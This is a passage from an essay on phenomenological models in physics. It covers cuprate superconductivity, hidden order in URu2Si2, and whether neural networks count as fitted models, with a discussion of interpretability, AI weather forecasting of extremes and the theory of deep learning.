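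Random sampling is an improvement, but dictionaries of physics and chemistry mainly explain terms that scientists still use, so failed ideas had little chance of being included. Many of the accepted items are also recent and have had less time to fail. And terms like "molecule" and "oxidation" are not predictive formulas of the kind at issue here. Mizrahi's result is a fair reply to Laudan's list, but it does not show that four out of five successful ideas last.

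One cannot say how much a formula's success means without knowing how many formulas people tried. Magnus and Callender use this point in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* to explain why sweeping arguments for and against realism never seem to settle anything. Suppose that one in a hundred proposed formulas reflects a real regularity, that all of these pass a test on new data, and that 5% of the others pass by luck. Out of 10,000 formulas, 100 real ones and 495 lucky ones would pass, so a formula that passed would have a 17% chance of being real. If half of the proposed formulas reflected real regularities, the chance would be 95%.

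Scientists' habits may help lucky successes persist. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulated research communities whose members could copy theories that seemed to be doing well. Communities that copied more had theories that looked somewhat better on average, though the correlation was weak (0.17). They avoided disasters but were less likely to produce outstanding theories. A simulation cannot establish why physicists held on to Sommerfeld's orbits, but how readily they excused the anomalies fits the pattern.

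To measure a real success rate, someone would have to take, say, every empirical formula that physics journals published in 1885, including the forgotten ones, and find out what became of each.

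## What can be learned while the mechanism is still unknown?

Physicists have resolved most of the cases described so far, but two that date from the mid-1980s remain open. In the copper-oxide superconductors, or cuprates, they know the order parameter but disagree about what produces it. In URu₂Si₂, a compound of uranium, ruthenium and silicon, they have studied a phase transition for four decades without agreeing on what the order parameter is.

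### Old equations for a new superconductor

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found that a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen starts to lose its resistance near 35 K. A year later yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO) reached 93 K, above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. Both materials are cuprates, which all contain flat layers of copper and oxygen. The parent compounds are insulating antiferromagnets, and they become superconductors when chemists add electrons to the layers or remove them, a process called doping.

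Physicists could apply the Ginzburg–Landau equations to the superconductor YBCO almost immediately, without knowing what holds its electron pairs together. In 1987 experimenters found that magnetic flux in YBCO comes in the same steps as in tin, which showed that its electrons also pair. The coherence length ξ is about 1.5 nanometres and the penetration depth about 150, which gives a ratio κ of about 100 and an upper critical field near 146 tesla. Physicists did have to let the equations' constants depend on direction, because YBCO is layered, and to allow for strong fluctuations, which can melt the vortex lattice.

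The isotope effect, which had been a useful clue for mercury, was much weaker in YBCO. If the vibrations of the oxygen atoms set Tc, replacing oxygen-16 with oxygen-18 should lower it by about 5 K. In the best samples it falls by less than 0.5 K. The shift is larger in samples with less doping, so vibrations may still play some part in setting Tc.

### Testing the sign of the order parameter

In the simplest form of BCS theory, the gap Δ is the same for electrons moving in any direction. Physicists call this s-wave pairing. In the d-wave pairing proposed for cuprates,

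Δ = Δ₀ cos 2φ,

where φ is the angle between the electron's momentum and one set of copper–oxygen bonds. Δ is positive along those bonds, negative along the bonds at right angles to them, and zero halfway between.

By the early 1990s several kinds of measurement favoured d-wave pairing, but most of them depended only on the size of Δ. An s-wave gap that becomes very small along the diagonals would look much the same. *d-wave pairing symmetry in cuprate superconductors* calls the interpretation of these techniques model-dependent. The d-wave order parameter changes sign, which means its phase shifts by half a turn, so a direct test had to measure phase.

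The current through a weak link between two superconductors, such as a thin barrier, is proportional to the sine of the phase difference across it. In 1992 Manfred Sigrist and Maurice Rice proposed using this for cuprates. The following year Dale Wollman, Dale Van Harlingen and colleagues in Illinois joined two adjacent faces of a YBCO crystal with a loop of lead, an s-wave superconductor. The total current through the two links is

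I = I₀ sin θ + I₀ sin(θ + 2πΦ/Φ₀ + δ),

where Φ is the flux through the loop and Φ₀ the flux quantum. The extra phase δ is zero if both faces have the same sign of Δ, and π if the signs are opposite. The largest current that the loop can carry is then

2I₀ |cos(πΦ/Φ₀ + δ/2)|.

This is greatest at zero flux for s-wave pairing, but for d-wave pairing it vanishes there and is greatest at half a flux quantum. The Illinois group found a shift close to half a quantum, after correcting for the magnetic field of the loop's own current. But flux trapped in the crystal could have produced a similar shift.

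In 1994 Chang Tsuei, John Kirtley and colleagues at IBM used a design that needed no applied current. They grew a YBCO film on three crystals fused together at different angles and cut a ring around the point where all three met. The ring crossed three boundaries, each of them a weak link. Which direction one calls positive is arbitrary in each crystal, but reversing the choice in one crystal changes the sign at two boundaries. Whether the number of sign changes around the ring is odd or even is therefore a physical fact. The IBM group chose angles that make it odd for d-wave pairing. The phase can then match up around the ring only if a current supplies the missing half-turn, and the flux has to be

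Φ = (n + ½)Φ₀, with n a whole number.

A ring that crosses three grain boundaries carries half a quantum of magnetic flux even in its lowest-energy state. In a ring about 50 micrometres across, this corresponds to a field of roughly half a microtesla, a hundredth of the Earth's. A scanning magnetic microscope detected the half quantum in the three-boundary ring but not in rings on the same film that crossed two boundaries or none.

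A later ring, with angles that should give an even number of sign changes, showed no half quantum of flux, so boundary defects alone could not explain the effect. *Progress and perspectives on the electron-doped cuprates* (2009) reports that Tsuei and Kirtley also saw half a quantum in cuprates with added electrons. *What do the phase-sensitive experiments tell us?* objects that these tests measure the symmetry of the shared quantum state, not of the individual pairs. The two symmetries are the same in BCS theory, so the objection matters mainly to someone who already doubts that picture. It does not affect the use of the Ginzburg–Landau equations, which describe the shared state.

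### How repulsion can make pairs

A simplified version of the gap equation shows what d-wave symmetry excludes. Let Δ₁ be the gap for electrons moving along one set of bonds and Δ₂ the gap along the other. A repulsion of strength u scatters pairs within each group, and one of strength v scatters them from one group to the other. Then

Δ₁ = −K(uΔ₁ + vΔ₂) and Δ₂ = −K(uΔ₂ + vΔ₁),

where K is a positive integral like the one in BCS theory. If the gaps are equal, 1 = −K(u + v), which is impossible when both forces are repulsive. If they have opposite signs,

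1 = K(v − u),

which has a solution whenever v is larger than u. Electrons can thus pair although they repel each other, provided the repulsion is stronger when it changes their direction a lot. Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, traces the general idea to Landau, who noted that pairs can form if the force is attractive for just one value of their angular momentum.

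An attraction that is equal in all directions makes u and v negative and favours gaps of the same sign. The d-wave result therefore ruled out the standard vibration mechanism as the main cause, along with any other theory that requires s-wave pairs. Vibrations could still contribute, because those that deflect electrons only slightly make u smaller or negative, which helps d-wave pairing.

### The remaining candidates

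Spin fluctuations are the most widely studied candidate. Doping destroys the alternating magnetic pattern of the parent compound but leaves short-lived patches of it, and these could transmit a force between electrons as vibrations of the ions do in tin. The fluctuations mostly scatter electrons through large changes of momentum, which makes v large. According to *Spin Fluctuations and Superconductivity around the Magnetic Instability*, microscopic calculations based on them give d-wave pairing over a fairly wide range of repulsion strengths. Anthony Leggett objected that the electrons that pair also produce the fluctuations, so the force should weaken as more of them pair. This difficulty, which Bathinda considers serious, does not arise when vibrations of the ions transmit the force.

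Philip Anderson thought no intermediary was needed. Electrons with opposite spins on neighbouring copper atoms have a lower energy because they can hop briefly onto each other's sites. This "superexchange" has a strength J of about 0.12 electronvolts. It acts within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, about twenty times faster than ions respond, and Anderson argued against treating such a fast force as an exchange of slow fluctuations.

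J is inversely proportional to the cube of the energy needed to move an electron from oxygen to copper, so a 10% reduction in that energy raises J by 37%. In 2022 Shane O'Mahony, Séamus Davis and colleagues used this to test Anderson's idea. They chose a bismuth-based cuprate in which the distance between the copper atoms and the oxygen atoms above them varies in a natural ripple, repeating every 2.6 nanometres. With a scanning microscope they mapped this energy and the density of electron pairs. The density fell as the energy rose, at a rate that agreed reasonably well with a calculation. Science Foundation Ireland announced in *Key advance in physics research could help enable super-efficient electrical power* (2022) that the researchers had "cracked" the problem. Four years later, Bathinda called the result important but left open whether the field would accept it as the solution. Spin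 fluctuations also get their strength from J, so the experiment does not clearly distinguish that explanation from Anderson's.

A third group of theorists derives pairing from repulsion alone, as in the equations above. Bathinda notes that this has a clear picture only when the repulsion is weak, and in cuprates it is strong. *Gaps in unconventional superconductors* (2026) adds to the candidates fluctuations of charge, of the electrons' preferred direction and of tiny circulating currents, any of which might act together with vibrations. *Cooper Pairing Mediated by Onsite Exchange* (July 2026) states that no consensus has formed since 1986, and proposes another mechanism.

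In October 2026 a team led from Bristol published the strongest recent evidence for spin fluctuations. AZoM's *New Evidence Links Electron Spin Fluctuations to High-Temperature Superconducting States* (2026) describes how the team grew a film of lanthanum cerium copper oxide in which Tc falls smoothly from its maximum at one end to zero at the other, then measured the resistance at closely spaced points. Whatever binds electrons should also scatter them, so the resistance should reflect the strength of the interaction. Nigel Hussey, one of the study's leaders, called the result a "smoking gun" that "solves part of the equation".

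Engineers Online's *Het mysterie van hoge-temperatuur-supergeleiding ontrafeld* (2026) notes that the finding covers a single family of materials. That family has added electrons and superconducts only below about 30 K, while the cuprates with the highest critical temperatures have electrons removed. A link between scattering and Tc along one film could also arise if a third property controls both.

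Physicists also disagree about the pseudogap, a partial loss of low-energy electron states that many cuprates show well above Tc. *Equivalence of pseudogap and pairing energy in a cuprate high-temperature superconductor* (2024) uses the noise of a tunnelling current, which is louder when charges arrive in pairs, and concludes that the pseudogap is related to pairing. But McRae's *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (2026) reports evidence of two competing states, which suggests that the pseudogap may not promote superconductivity. The noise data are not decisive, because the simulations used to interpret them gave no robust numbers.

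### A transition in an unknown quantity

URu₂Si₂ is a metal whose unit cell is a box with a square base. When experimenters cooled it through 17.5 K in 1985, its specific heat jumped, as it does in a textbook Landau transition. The entropy lost per uranium atom is about a fifth of what an atom would lose by settling into one of two equally likely states. Neutron experiments soon found weak antiferromagnetism, but the magnetic moment per uranium atom was only about 3% of an electron's, far too small to explain the jump in specific heat. Physicists have called the phase "hidden order" ever since.

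By 2019 theorists had proposed order parameters of eleven different symmetry types. Eight have one component and three have two. Ghosh, Matty and colleagues (2019), in *One-Component Order Parameter in URu2Si2 Uncovered by Resonant Ultrasound Spectroscopy*, set out to decide between the two groups without assuming any mechanism. (The journal version appeared in 2020.)

Their method relies on how the order changes the crystal's stiffness. Suppose one compresses the crystal by a small strain s. If c is the stiffness and q the strength of the coupling to the unknown η, Landau's free energy becomes

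F = F₀ + a(T − Tc)η² + bη⁴ + ½cs² + qsη².

Minimizing with respect to η gives, below Tc,

F = F₀ + ½cs² − [a(T − Tc) + qs]²/4b.

The stiffness is the second derivative with respect to s, so it drops suddenly by q²/2b at the transition.

Stretching the crystal's square base along one side and squeezing it along the other produces a shear strain s. Turning the crystal by 90° reverses the sign of s but leaves the square of a one-component order parameter η unchanged, so the free energy cannot contain the term sη². The lowest allowed coupling is s²η². Because η² grows gradually from zero below Tc, this coupling changes the slope of the shear stiffness at Tc without making it jump. If the order parameter has two components, ηx and ηy, the turn also reverses the sign of ηx² − ηy², which can then couple directly to s and make the shear stiffness jump.

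Ghosh and colleagues vibrated a crystal about three millimetres across and followed 29 of its resonance frequencies through the transition. By locking onto each resonance instead of sweeping across it at every temperature, they reduced the noise by a factor of 30 and saw jumps that earlier experiments had missed. They then calculated the six elastic constants. Two of the three compression constants jumped, and they expected the jump in the third to be too small to detect. The shear constants changed only in slope, so hidden order should have one component.

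A shear jump could exist but be too small to detect. The researchers reply that in other materials whose order parameters have several components, the coupling is about as strong for shear as for compression.

### What the neural network contributed

The conventional calculation matches every measured resonance to a computed one, so it fails if even one resonance is missed. It also needs a well-shaped crystal, and the purest crystals of URu₂Si₂ are small and hard to polish. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to classify the frequency jumps directly.

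Each network took the 29 jumps, sorted by size and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, passed them through 20 artificial neurons, and returned a confidence for one component or two. Each had only about 640 fitted numbers. The training data were 10,000 simulated sets of jumps of each type, with randomly chosen elastic constants, crystal shapes and missing resonances. Ten networks learned to classify such data with about 90% accuracy. Their average confidence in one component was 83% for the large crystal and 90% for a purer, irregular one that the usual method could not have analysed.

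Landau's symmetry argument supplied the two categories, and the researchers used the equations of elasticity to simulate the training data. They could check the networks' answer for the first crystal against the conventional method, and the networks gave the same answer for a better sample. The percentages are modest, and relying on them means assuming that the simulations resemble the real crystals. Without the conventional result, they would be fairly weak evidence.

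The study ruled out the proposals with a two-component order parameter but left eight one-component types possible. *Hidden order and beyond* (2019) treats this result as a constraint that further experiments can tighten.

In October 2026 Madden, Kociubinski and Montfrooij (2026), in *Occupancy Driven Phase Transitions in Gapped Systems*, proposed that there is no order parameter to find. In their model, excitations have an energy gap that shrinks as more of them appear. If a fraction n of two-level systems is excited, the gap is

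Δ = Δ₀√(1 − α²n²),

where α measures how strongly the excitations disturb one another. Heat creates excitations, which lower the gap and make further ones cheaper. For α = 2.5 this runs away when about 33% are excited, at kT = 0.80Δ₀, although the gap is still 57% of its original size. The specific heat diverges there without any change of symmetry.

The argument for URu₂Si₂ depends largely on a comparison with superfluid helium, in which entropy and the damping of excitations change with temperature in almost the same way. But helium has an order parameter, so the resemblance cannot show that URu₂Si₂ lacks one. Madden and colleagues also acknowledge that the material may enter another phase before it reaches the instability. In the two-level model, n would then have to jump, which implies latent heat, but the transition at 17.5 K appears continuous.

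### A missing cause and a missing variable

Even with η unknown, Landau's theory makes testable predictions about URu₂Si₂. Strain shifts the transition temperature by −q/a per unit of s, and the specific heat jumps by a²Tc/2b. Combining these with the drop in stiffness gives

drop in stiffness = (jump in specific heat / Tc) × (shift of Tc per unit of strain)².

Experimenters can measure all three quantities without knowing what has ordered.

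But these measurements cannot determine a and b separately, because changing the unit of η changes both constants and leaves every quantity in the equation the same. In a magnet, physicists can apply a magnetic field and obtain a from the response, but nobody knows what to apply to URu₂Si₂. Without knowing what η is, physicists also cannot interpret the gradient term, so they cannot calculate how thick a boundary between two ordered regions should be. Theorists looking for the mechanism do not agree on what it should explain, since each proposal comes with its own order parameter.

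A mechanism for superconductivity in cuprates must produce pairs with charge 2e and d-wave symmetry. Several mechanisms can, so the symmetry doesn't help to choose among them. Physicists can design magnets from cuprates using measured values of Tc, λ and ξ, but they cannot reliably calculate the critical temperature of a compound that nobody has made. Chemists raised the critical temperature of cuprates from about 35 K in 1986 to about 134 K in 1993 largely by trying related compounds.

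## Is a neural network a phenomenological model?

A neural network is a long formula with many fitted constants. It takes a list of numbers z and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes

z′ = f(Wz − b),

where W is a table of constants called weights, b is a list of further constants, and f is a simple curve such as tanh. The units that produce the numbers in z′ are called neurons. To train the network, a computer compares its predictions with known answers, calculates the error E, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

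W′ = W − α ∂E/∂W.

Here α is a small step size. The computer repeats this update many thousands of times. Neither formula refers to what produced the data, so a trained network, like Landau's polynomial, predicts without a mechanism.

### The case for the comparison

*Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, by Termine, Ratti and Facchini, lists four features of phenomenological models on which philosophers broadly agree. The people who build these models choose a convenient mathematical form without postulating hidden structure, adjust it to fit the data instead of deriving it from theory, start from measurements, and use the result to predict rather than explain. Termine and colleagues find all four features in neural networks, though they call the two kinds of model similar, not identical. They imagine a network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, which an engineer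 could retrain to find arthritis in knee images without learning anything about knees.

Physicists also applied Landau's expansion to one subject after another, but each time they had to find the order parameter and work out which terms the symmetry allowed. Judged by these four features, his theory is an odd example of a phenomenological model, because its polynomial came from a symmetry argument and not from measurements. Guggenheim's fitted curve for the densities of fluids and the square root that Gorter and Casimir put into their free energy are more like a neural network.

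One objection is that theory enters a network through its design and training data. Termine and colleagues accept that it often does. Biologists sort their databases by categories they already use, and the designers of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, built in what biochemists knew about folding. Termine and colleagues reply that an engineer can build an accurate network without such knowledge, and that the theory behind a data set plays no part in the fitting. The small networks that classified the hidden order of URu₂Si₂ support the second claim, since a standard procedure fitted their constants. But that procedure needed categories and training data, and both came from theory.

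In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model as any fixed function that uses fitted parameters to turn a measurement into a prediction. By their definition, a neural network differs from Newton's law of gravity only in size. They call a model interpretable if people can understand or approximate its inner workings, and explainable if people can connect those workings with existing knowledge of the subject.

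Physicists often know what each constant in an established formula does but can't explain why the formula has the form it does. For example, astronomers use a formula made of two joined power laws to describe how dark matter thins out around a galaxy. They can see how each constant changes the curve, but they fitted the constants to simulations and cannot explain the curve's shape. Similarly, physicists in 1850 knew how resistance affected current but could not explain why Ohm's law held.

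### What eighty thousand constants mean

The argument against calling a neural network a phenomenological model starts with Landau's polynomial, which leaves out the atoms but has no hidden parts of its own. A physicist who uses a network instead has to find out both what produces the phenomenon and how the network makes its predictions.

Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025), in *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, looked inside a neural network that predicted something they understood well, the flow of a thin gas past a regular array of cylinders. When molecules travel about as far between collisions as the cylinders are wide, the ordinary equations of fluid flow fail, and physicists use the Boltzmann equation, which tracks how many molecules at each place have each velocity. The network took a position and the Knudsen number (the distance between collisions divided by the cylinder width) and returned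 the gas's velocity, pressure and stresses. It had nine layers of 100 neurons, with a little over 80,000 constants in total. It was trained on simulations of the molecules, with a penalty for violating conservation of mass and momentum.

The network reproduced the flow, and Tucny and colleagues then examined its weights. When a computer solves the Boltzmann equation on a grid, each point exchanges gas only with its neighbours, so the table of coefficients has nonzero entries only near its diagonal. They had hoped to see a similar pattern in the network, but the weights in both the first and the last of these layers followed a bell curve centred on zero, like random numbers. They concluded that the network reaches the same result as the simulation in a way that shows no visible trace of the physics. They ask whether, if this happens in a problem of moderate complexity, insight might become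 "a luxury we can no longer afford" in harder ones. The phrase "end of insight" comes from the mathematician Steven Strogatz.

Their evidence is thin for the question it raises. A bell curve shows how often each value occurs, but not where it sits in the table. The entries in the table that describes a rotation in 100 dimensions usually follow a bell curve too, although the table is perfectly orderly. Shuffling the weights of the gas network would leave the curve unchanged but ruin the predictions, so whatever the training achieved depends on how the weights are arranged. Neurons within a layer also have no natural order, since swapping two of them along with their connections changes no prediction. A pattern near the diagonal would therefore appear only by luck. Tucny and colleagues acknowledge that their expectation assumed such an order, and that they studied a single example.

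The swap does reveal a difference from Landau's theory. His constant a determines how strongly a magnet above Tc responds to a field, and an experimenter can measure it separately. A single weight in a network has no such meaning. Gambhir and colleagues compare reading a large network to predicting the output of a random-number program from its code, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. A gas presents a similar problem. The velocities of its molecules also follow a bell curve, and nobody learns about pressure by reading them one at a time. But physicists know which averages to take for a gas, which they don't know for most networks.

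A good fit is also weaker evidence for a model with many constants. Landau's theory has so few that it can fail to fit the data, whereas a large enough network could match its training data by memorizing them. Gambhir and colleagues treat a look-up table as the extreme case, since it reproduces old data perfectly but is useless for predicting new data. Large networks nevertheless often predict new data well, partly because the usual training procedures favour smooth functions, much as Landau assumed a smooth free energy. Landau stated his assumption, though, and physicists could work out what followed when it failed. In networks, the preference for smoothness is often a side effect of training, and it helps only if the data happen to be smooth.

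### Symmetry and the limits of validity

Missing symmetry is not an essential difference, because engineers can add it. If N(η) is the output of any network, then

½[N(η) + N(−η)]

is the same for η and −η, as the free energy of a magnet has to be. Gambhir and colleagues list networks that respect rotations and reflections in images of galaxies, and others that respect the symmetries of relativity in particle collisions. Symmetry achieves less in a network, however. Together with the smallness of η, it left Landau with two coefficients, while the symmetrized network has as many weights as before.

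Gambhir and colleagues also argue that readers can see where a readable formula will fail, but not where a network will. In Newton's law, for example, the force grows without limit as the distance r goes to zero, so anyone reading it will distrust it there. This is true of Newton's law, but readers can't see where many other short formulas fail, among them Ohm's law and Landau's polynomial far below Tc.

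Physicists could work out from Landau's theory itself where it applied. The theory assumes that η is small, which restricts it to temperatures near Tc, and Ginzburg could use its constants to estimate how close to Tc it could be used before it failed. Nobody can do the same for a typical network, because it has no stated approximation whose error one could estimate. Engineers can train a network to output uncertainty estimates and check them against outcomes, but such a check covers only the kinds of cases that have already occurred.

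### Record heat as a test

Weather forecasting shows how networks behave outside their training data. Forecasting centres have long computed the weather from the equations of physics. Networks trained on decades of past weather now often make smaller errors on average, using a fraction of the computing power. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues concluded that such networks are worse than physics-based models at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, reported that this is because the networks have difficulty with events that have no precedent in their training data. If this were the full explanation, it would be strong evidence that fitted networks differ from physical laws.

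Part of the effect comes from how engineers train the networks, which is often to minimize the average squared error. Suppose that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 °C or 40 °C, and that the record is 39 °C. The forecast that minimizes the average squared error is 38 °C, so the network won't forecast a record even if it represents the odds perfectly.

The choice of score also matters. A forecaster who always predicted 40 °C would look flawless if checked only on days when the record fell. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three networks with the main physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used forecasts for 2022 and defined a record as any value outside the 1979–2017 range for that place and month. The physics model tended to win when they scored only the observed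 records, while the networks generally won on scores that also count false alarms. One of those scores is not neutral either, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. The networks tended to miss records, and the physics model tended to raise false alarms. Biegert and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how high the forecasts run, and much less to how well the models distinguish record days from other days.

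Correcting for such biases changes the ranking. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to every model and found that networks gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record-level thresholds.

Forecasts that state probabilities allow another like-for-like comparison. Forecasters run a physics model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and newer networks can also produce a spread of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two such networks with the European Centre's set of physics runs on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every physics run, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. For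 the better network, WeatherNext2, the figure was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction lowered the figure for the physics runs to 9% to 16%, partly by making them predict records too often. At predicting whether a record would occur three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected runs, and the corrected runs scored 14% better than the uncorrected ones.

Wessel and colleagues attribute the earlier success of the single physics forecast to its being one possible course of the weather rather than an average. This cannot be the full explanation, because in the example above, a run that came out at 36 °C or 40 °C at random would have an average squared error of 8 on record days, compared with 4 for the steady forecast of 38 °C. Wessel and colleagues also found that the single forecast was hotter than the average of the physics runs on more than 80% of the records.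 It must therefore either run hot or contain information that the average lacks, and the false alarms that Biegert and colleagues found suggest that it runs hot.

Networks can therefore forecast unprecedented heat, though several studies still find that they underestimate the peak winds of storms. A record in London is only mildly novel for a network trained on weather from the whole globe. The full title of the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* adds that the models do so by learning from other regions. A climate unlike any on record would be a harder test. The polynomial that Pulzone and colleagues fitted to lead titanate passed a test more like that one when it correctly described a rigid crystal, a case outside its data.

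### Is a short formula enough?

Symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for a short formula that fits the data, could give people an equation they can read in place of a network they cannot. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) doubt that a short formula is enough. They classified 16 papers on finding equations by computer. All 16 treated brevity as at least part of what makes a model interpretable, but only two also asked whether the terms had a physical meaning.

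Their first example is a beam fixed at one end with a force F pulling on the other. Suppose that the computer finds

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

for the displacement u, with positive constants λ₁ and λ₂. An engineer recognizes the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as the stiffening of a strongly bent beam. The engineer also knows better than to believe the formula above F = λ₁/2λ₂, where pulling harder would bend the beam less. Now let F be the hours that a student spends preparing for a test and u the result. The formula is just as short, but nobody can say what its terms stand for or where it should stop working. The engineer's understanding came from knowing about beams.

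Another thought experiment concerns a substance with concentration c in a moving fluid, for which the computer finds

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0.

The terms with λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ describe the flow carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out, and a chemical reaction. The equation's last term matches no known process. We can never discover anything new this way if we discard terms for being unfamiliar, but if we keep this one, we have a formula that nobody understands.

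Gambhir and colleagues describe a similar choice. A program given data on gravity might return Newton's potential plus a small term in 1/r³. A physicist of Newton's time could blame the program's measure of simplicity, distrust the result, or conclude that Newton's theory is incomplete. General relativity does add a correction of that form, but the physicist could not have known from the formula alone which response was right.

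Rowan and Doostan therefore call a learned model interpretable only if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills an empirical gap in a model derived from them. Under this definition, a complicated formula for the energy stored in stretched rubber is interpretable because its place in the theory of elasticity is clear. Kepler's laws became interpretable only when Newton derived them about 70 years later. The two definitions give different results for most of the models that physicists have admired. The Ginzburg–Landau equations, published in 1950, were interpretable from the start under Gambhir and colleagues' definition, but under Rowan and Doostan's they became interpretable only when Gor'kov derived them in 1959.

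The stricter definition is close to asking for a mechanism. It also implies that newly discovered basic principles are never interpretable, an awkward consequence that Rowan and Doostan accept. And it puts the equations of 1950 in the same class as a neural network whose workings no one has examined, even though physicists could do a lot with those equations. Abrikosov, for example, found the vortex lattice by working through them with pencil and paper. The less demanding definition describes this use better.

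Rowan and Doostan still see value in short formulas, because someone may later derive them. Gor'kov could recognize his result as Landau's polynomial, but a derivation is unlikely to end in a particular set of 80,000 weights. A theorist could still test a derivation by comparing its results with a network's predictions. Feynman's theory of liquid helium had to match a measured curve, which a network could have stored. But Landau's polynomial also indicated what sort of quantity to look for, and a stored curve gives fewer hints of that kind.

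### Opacity or a missing link?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can learn from a model without knowing how it works inside. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents on a grid move away if too few of their neighbours are like them. It shows that mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods, and one can learn this without seeing the program's code. According to Sullivan, critics of opaque models should worry instead about "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model with the thing it is supposed to represent, because that is what limits understanding.

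She compares networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes dangerous moles from harmless ones in photographs. Medical research had already linked a mole's appearance to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to what doctors understand. Another network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its makers suggested a biological cause, but there was little independent evidence for one, and the network might have relied on grooming or the style of the photograph.

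The history of physics supports part of this. The Titius–Bode rule and Ptolemy's epicycles were easy to understand, but astronomers learned little from them about what moves the planets or determines their spacing, because the link between model and planets was missing or wrong. Physicists can learn a good deal about carbon dioxide from the Ising model because the renormalization group connects the two.

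But opacity can make the link harder to establish. Doctors may put a ruler beside moles that worry them, and a network could learn to detect the ruler. Medical knowledge about moles would then be no evidence for what the network does. A defender of Sullivan can answer that researchers could cover the rulers and see whether the predictions change, without reading any weights. But they can run this test only because someone thought of rulers. One can examine everything that a prediction depends on in a formula of three terms, whereas researchers can test a network only for the cues they suspect it uses. So Sullivan seems right that a missing link is the deeper problem, but too quick to treat opacity as a separate one.

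Eamon Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), looks instead at what scientists do with a network's output. He relies on an old distinction between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it. If a network only suggests where to look, and researchers then prove or test the idea by other means, the network's opacity does not weaken the result. His examples come from knot theory and earthquake research.

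Balmer's formula for hydrogen is a good parallel, because the ultraviolet lines confirmed it regardless of how he had found it. Duede's argument does not extend to cases where the network's output is itself the result. Nobody can establish tomorrow's temperature by other means before tomorrow, so a forecaster who relies on a network can judge it only by its past record. Duede's defence also assumes that people can turn what the network has found into a hypothesis, which may be the hardest step when the network has 80,000 weights and no obvious variables.

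### Networks as physical systems

Gambhir and colleagues claim that learned models differ only in size, but they exclude any model with so many parameters that it becomes a physical system in its own right. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose studying networks as physical systems and call the project "learning mechanics". They consider complexity a greater obstacle than opacity, since a researcher can record every weight at every step of training, which no one can do for the molecules of a gas. Like physicists, they look for solvable cases, useful limits and simple laws for averages.

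A network without the curve f is one of the solvable cases. The smallest interesting example has two weights and predicts w₁w₂x from an input x, when the right answer is sx. Apart from a constant factor, its average error is ½(s − w₁w₂)². If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and with w for both of them the error becomes

E = ½s² − sw² + ½w⁴.

This is Landau's polynomial below Tc, with s in place of a(Tc − T). It has a hump at w = 0 and valleys at w = ±√s, because changing the sign of both weights leaves the prediction the same. Training usually starts near zero, on top of the hump, where the slope is almost flat. For very small steps the product p = w² grows at the rate

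dp/dt = 2p(s − p),

slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at s. If p starts at 0.001, it takes 3.5 units of time to get halfway when s is 1, but only 1.3 units when s is 3. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that larger networks of this type can split into many independent equations of the same kind. They therefore learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. Ordinary networks, which do have the curve f, also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

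A second result concerns the step size α. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, the error is ½hw², and each step of training multiplies w by 1 − αh. The weight settles only if h is below 2/α; otherwise it swings back and forth ever more widely. With α = 0.02, the limit is 100. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that, in networks of several designs, the largest curvature climbs to about 2/α and then hovers there, although one would expect sensible training to stay well below this limit. Theorists have since explained the hovering: when the swings grow, the valley no longer resembles a parabola, and its shape pushes the weights toward flatter ground. Their equations closely match the measured paths of the weights. The initial climb is understood only for networks without the curve f.

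Theorists also study networks with infinitely many neurons per layer, much as physicists treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules. One version of this limit can be solved exactly, but its inner layers hardly change during training, so it leaves out how real networks develop internal features suited to their task. Scaling the weights differently restores this behaviour but makes the mathematics harder.

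None of this shows what the weights of the gas network represent. Simon and colleagues leave such questions to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the working parts of individual trained networks. They compare the relation between mechanistic interpretability and learning mechanics to that between biology and physics.

The best-known regularity of large networks also has no accepted explanation. Their error on new data falls as a power of the amount of training data, the number of weights and the amount of computation. Simon and colleagues list these power laws with the laws of Kepler and Ohm, as regularities that people found before they could derive them. Some theorists trace the exponents to the structure of the data, while other work suggests that they also depend on the network's design and training procedure, which would make them less universal than the critical exponents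 of fluids and magnets. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks, so engineers measure them on small networks and extrapolate to plan the training of larger ones.

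## Have opaque models taught physicists anything new?

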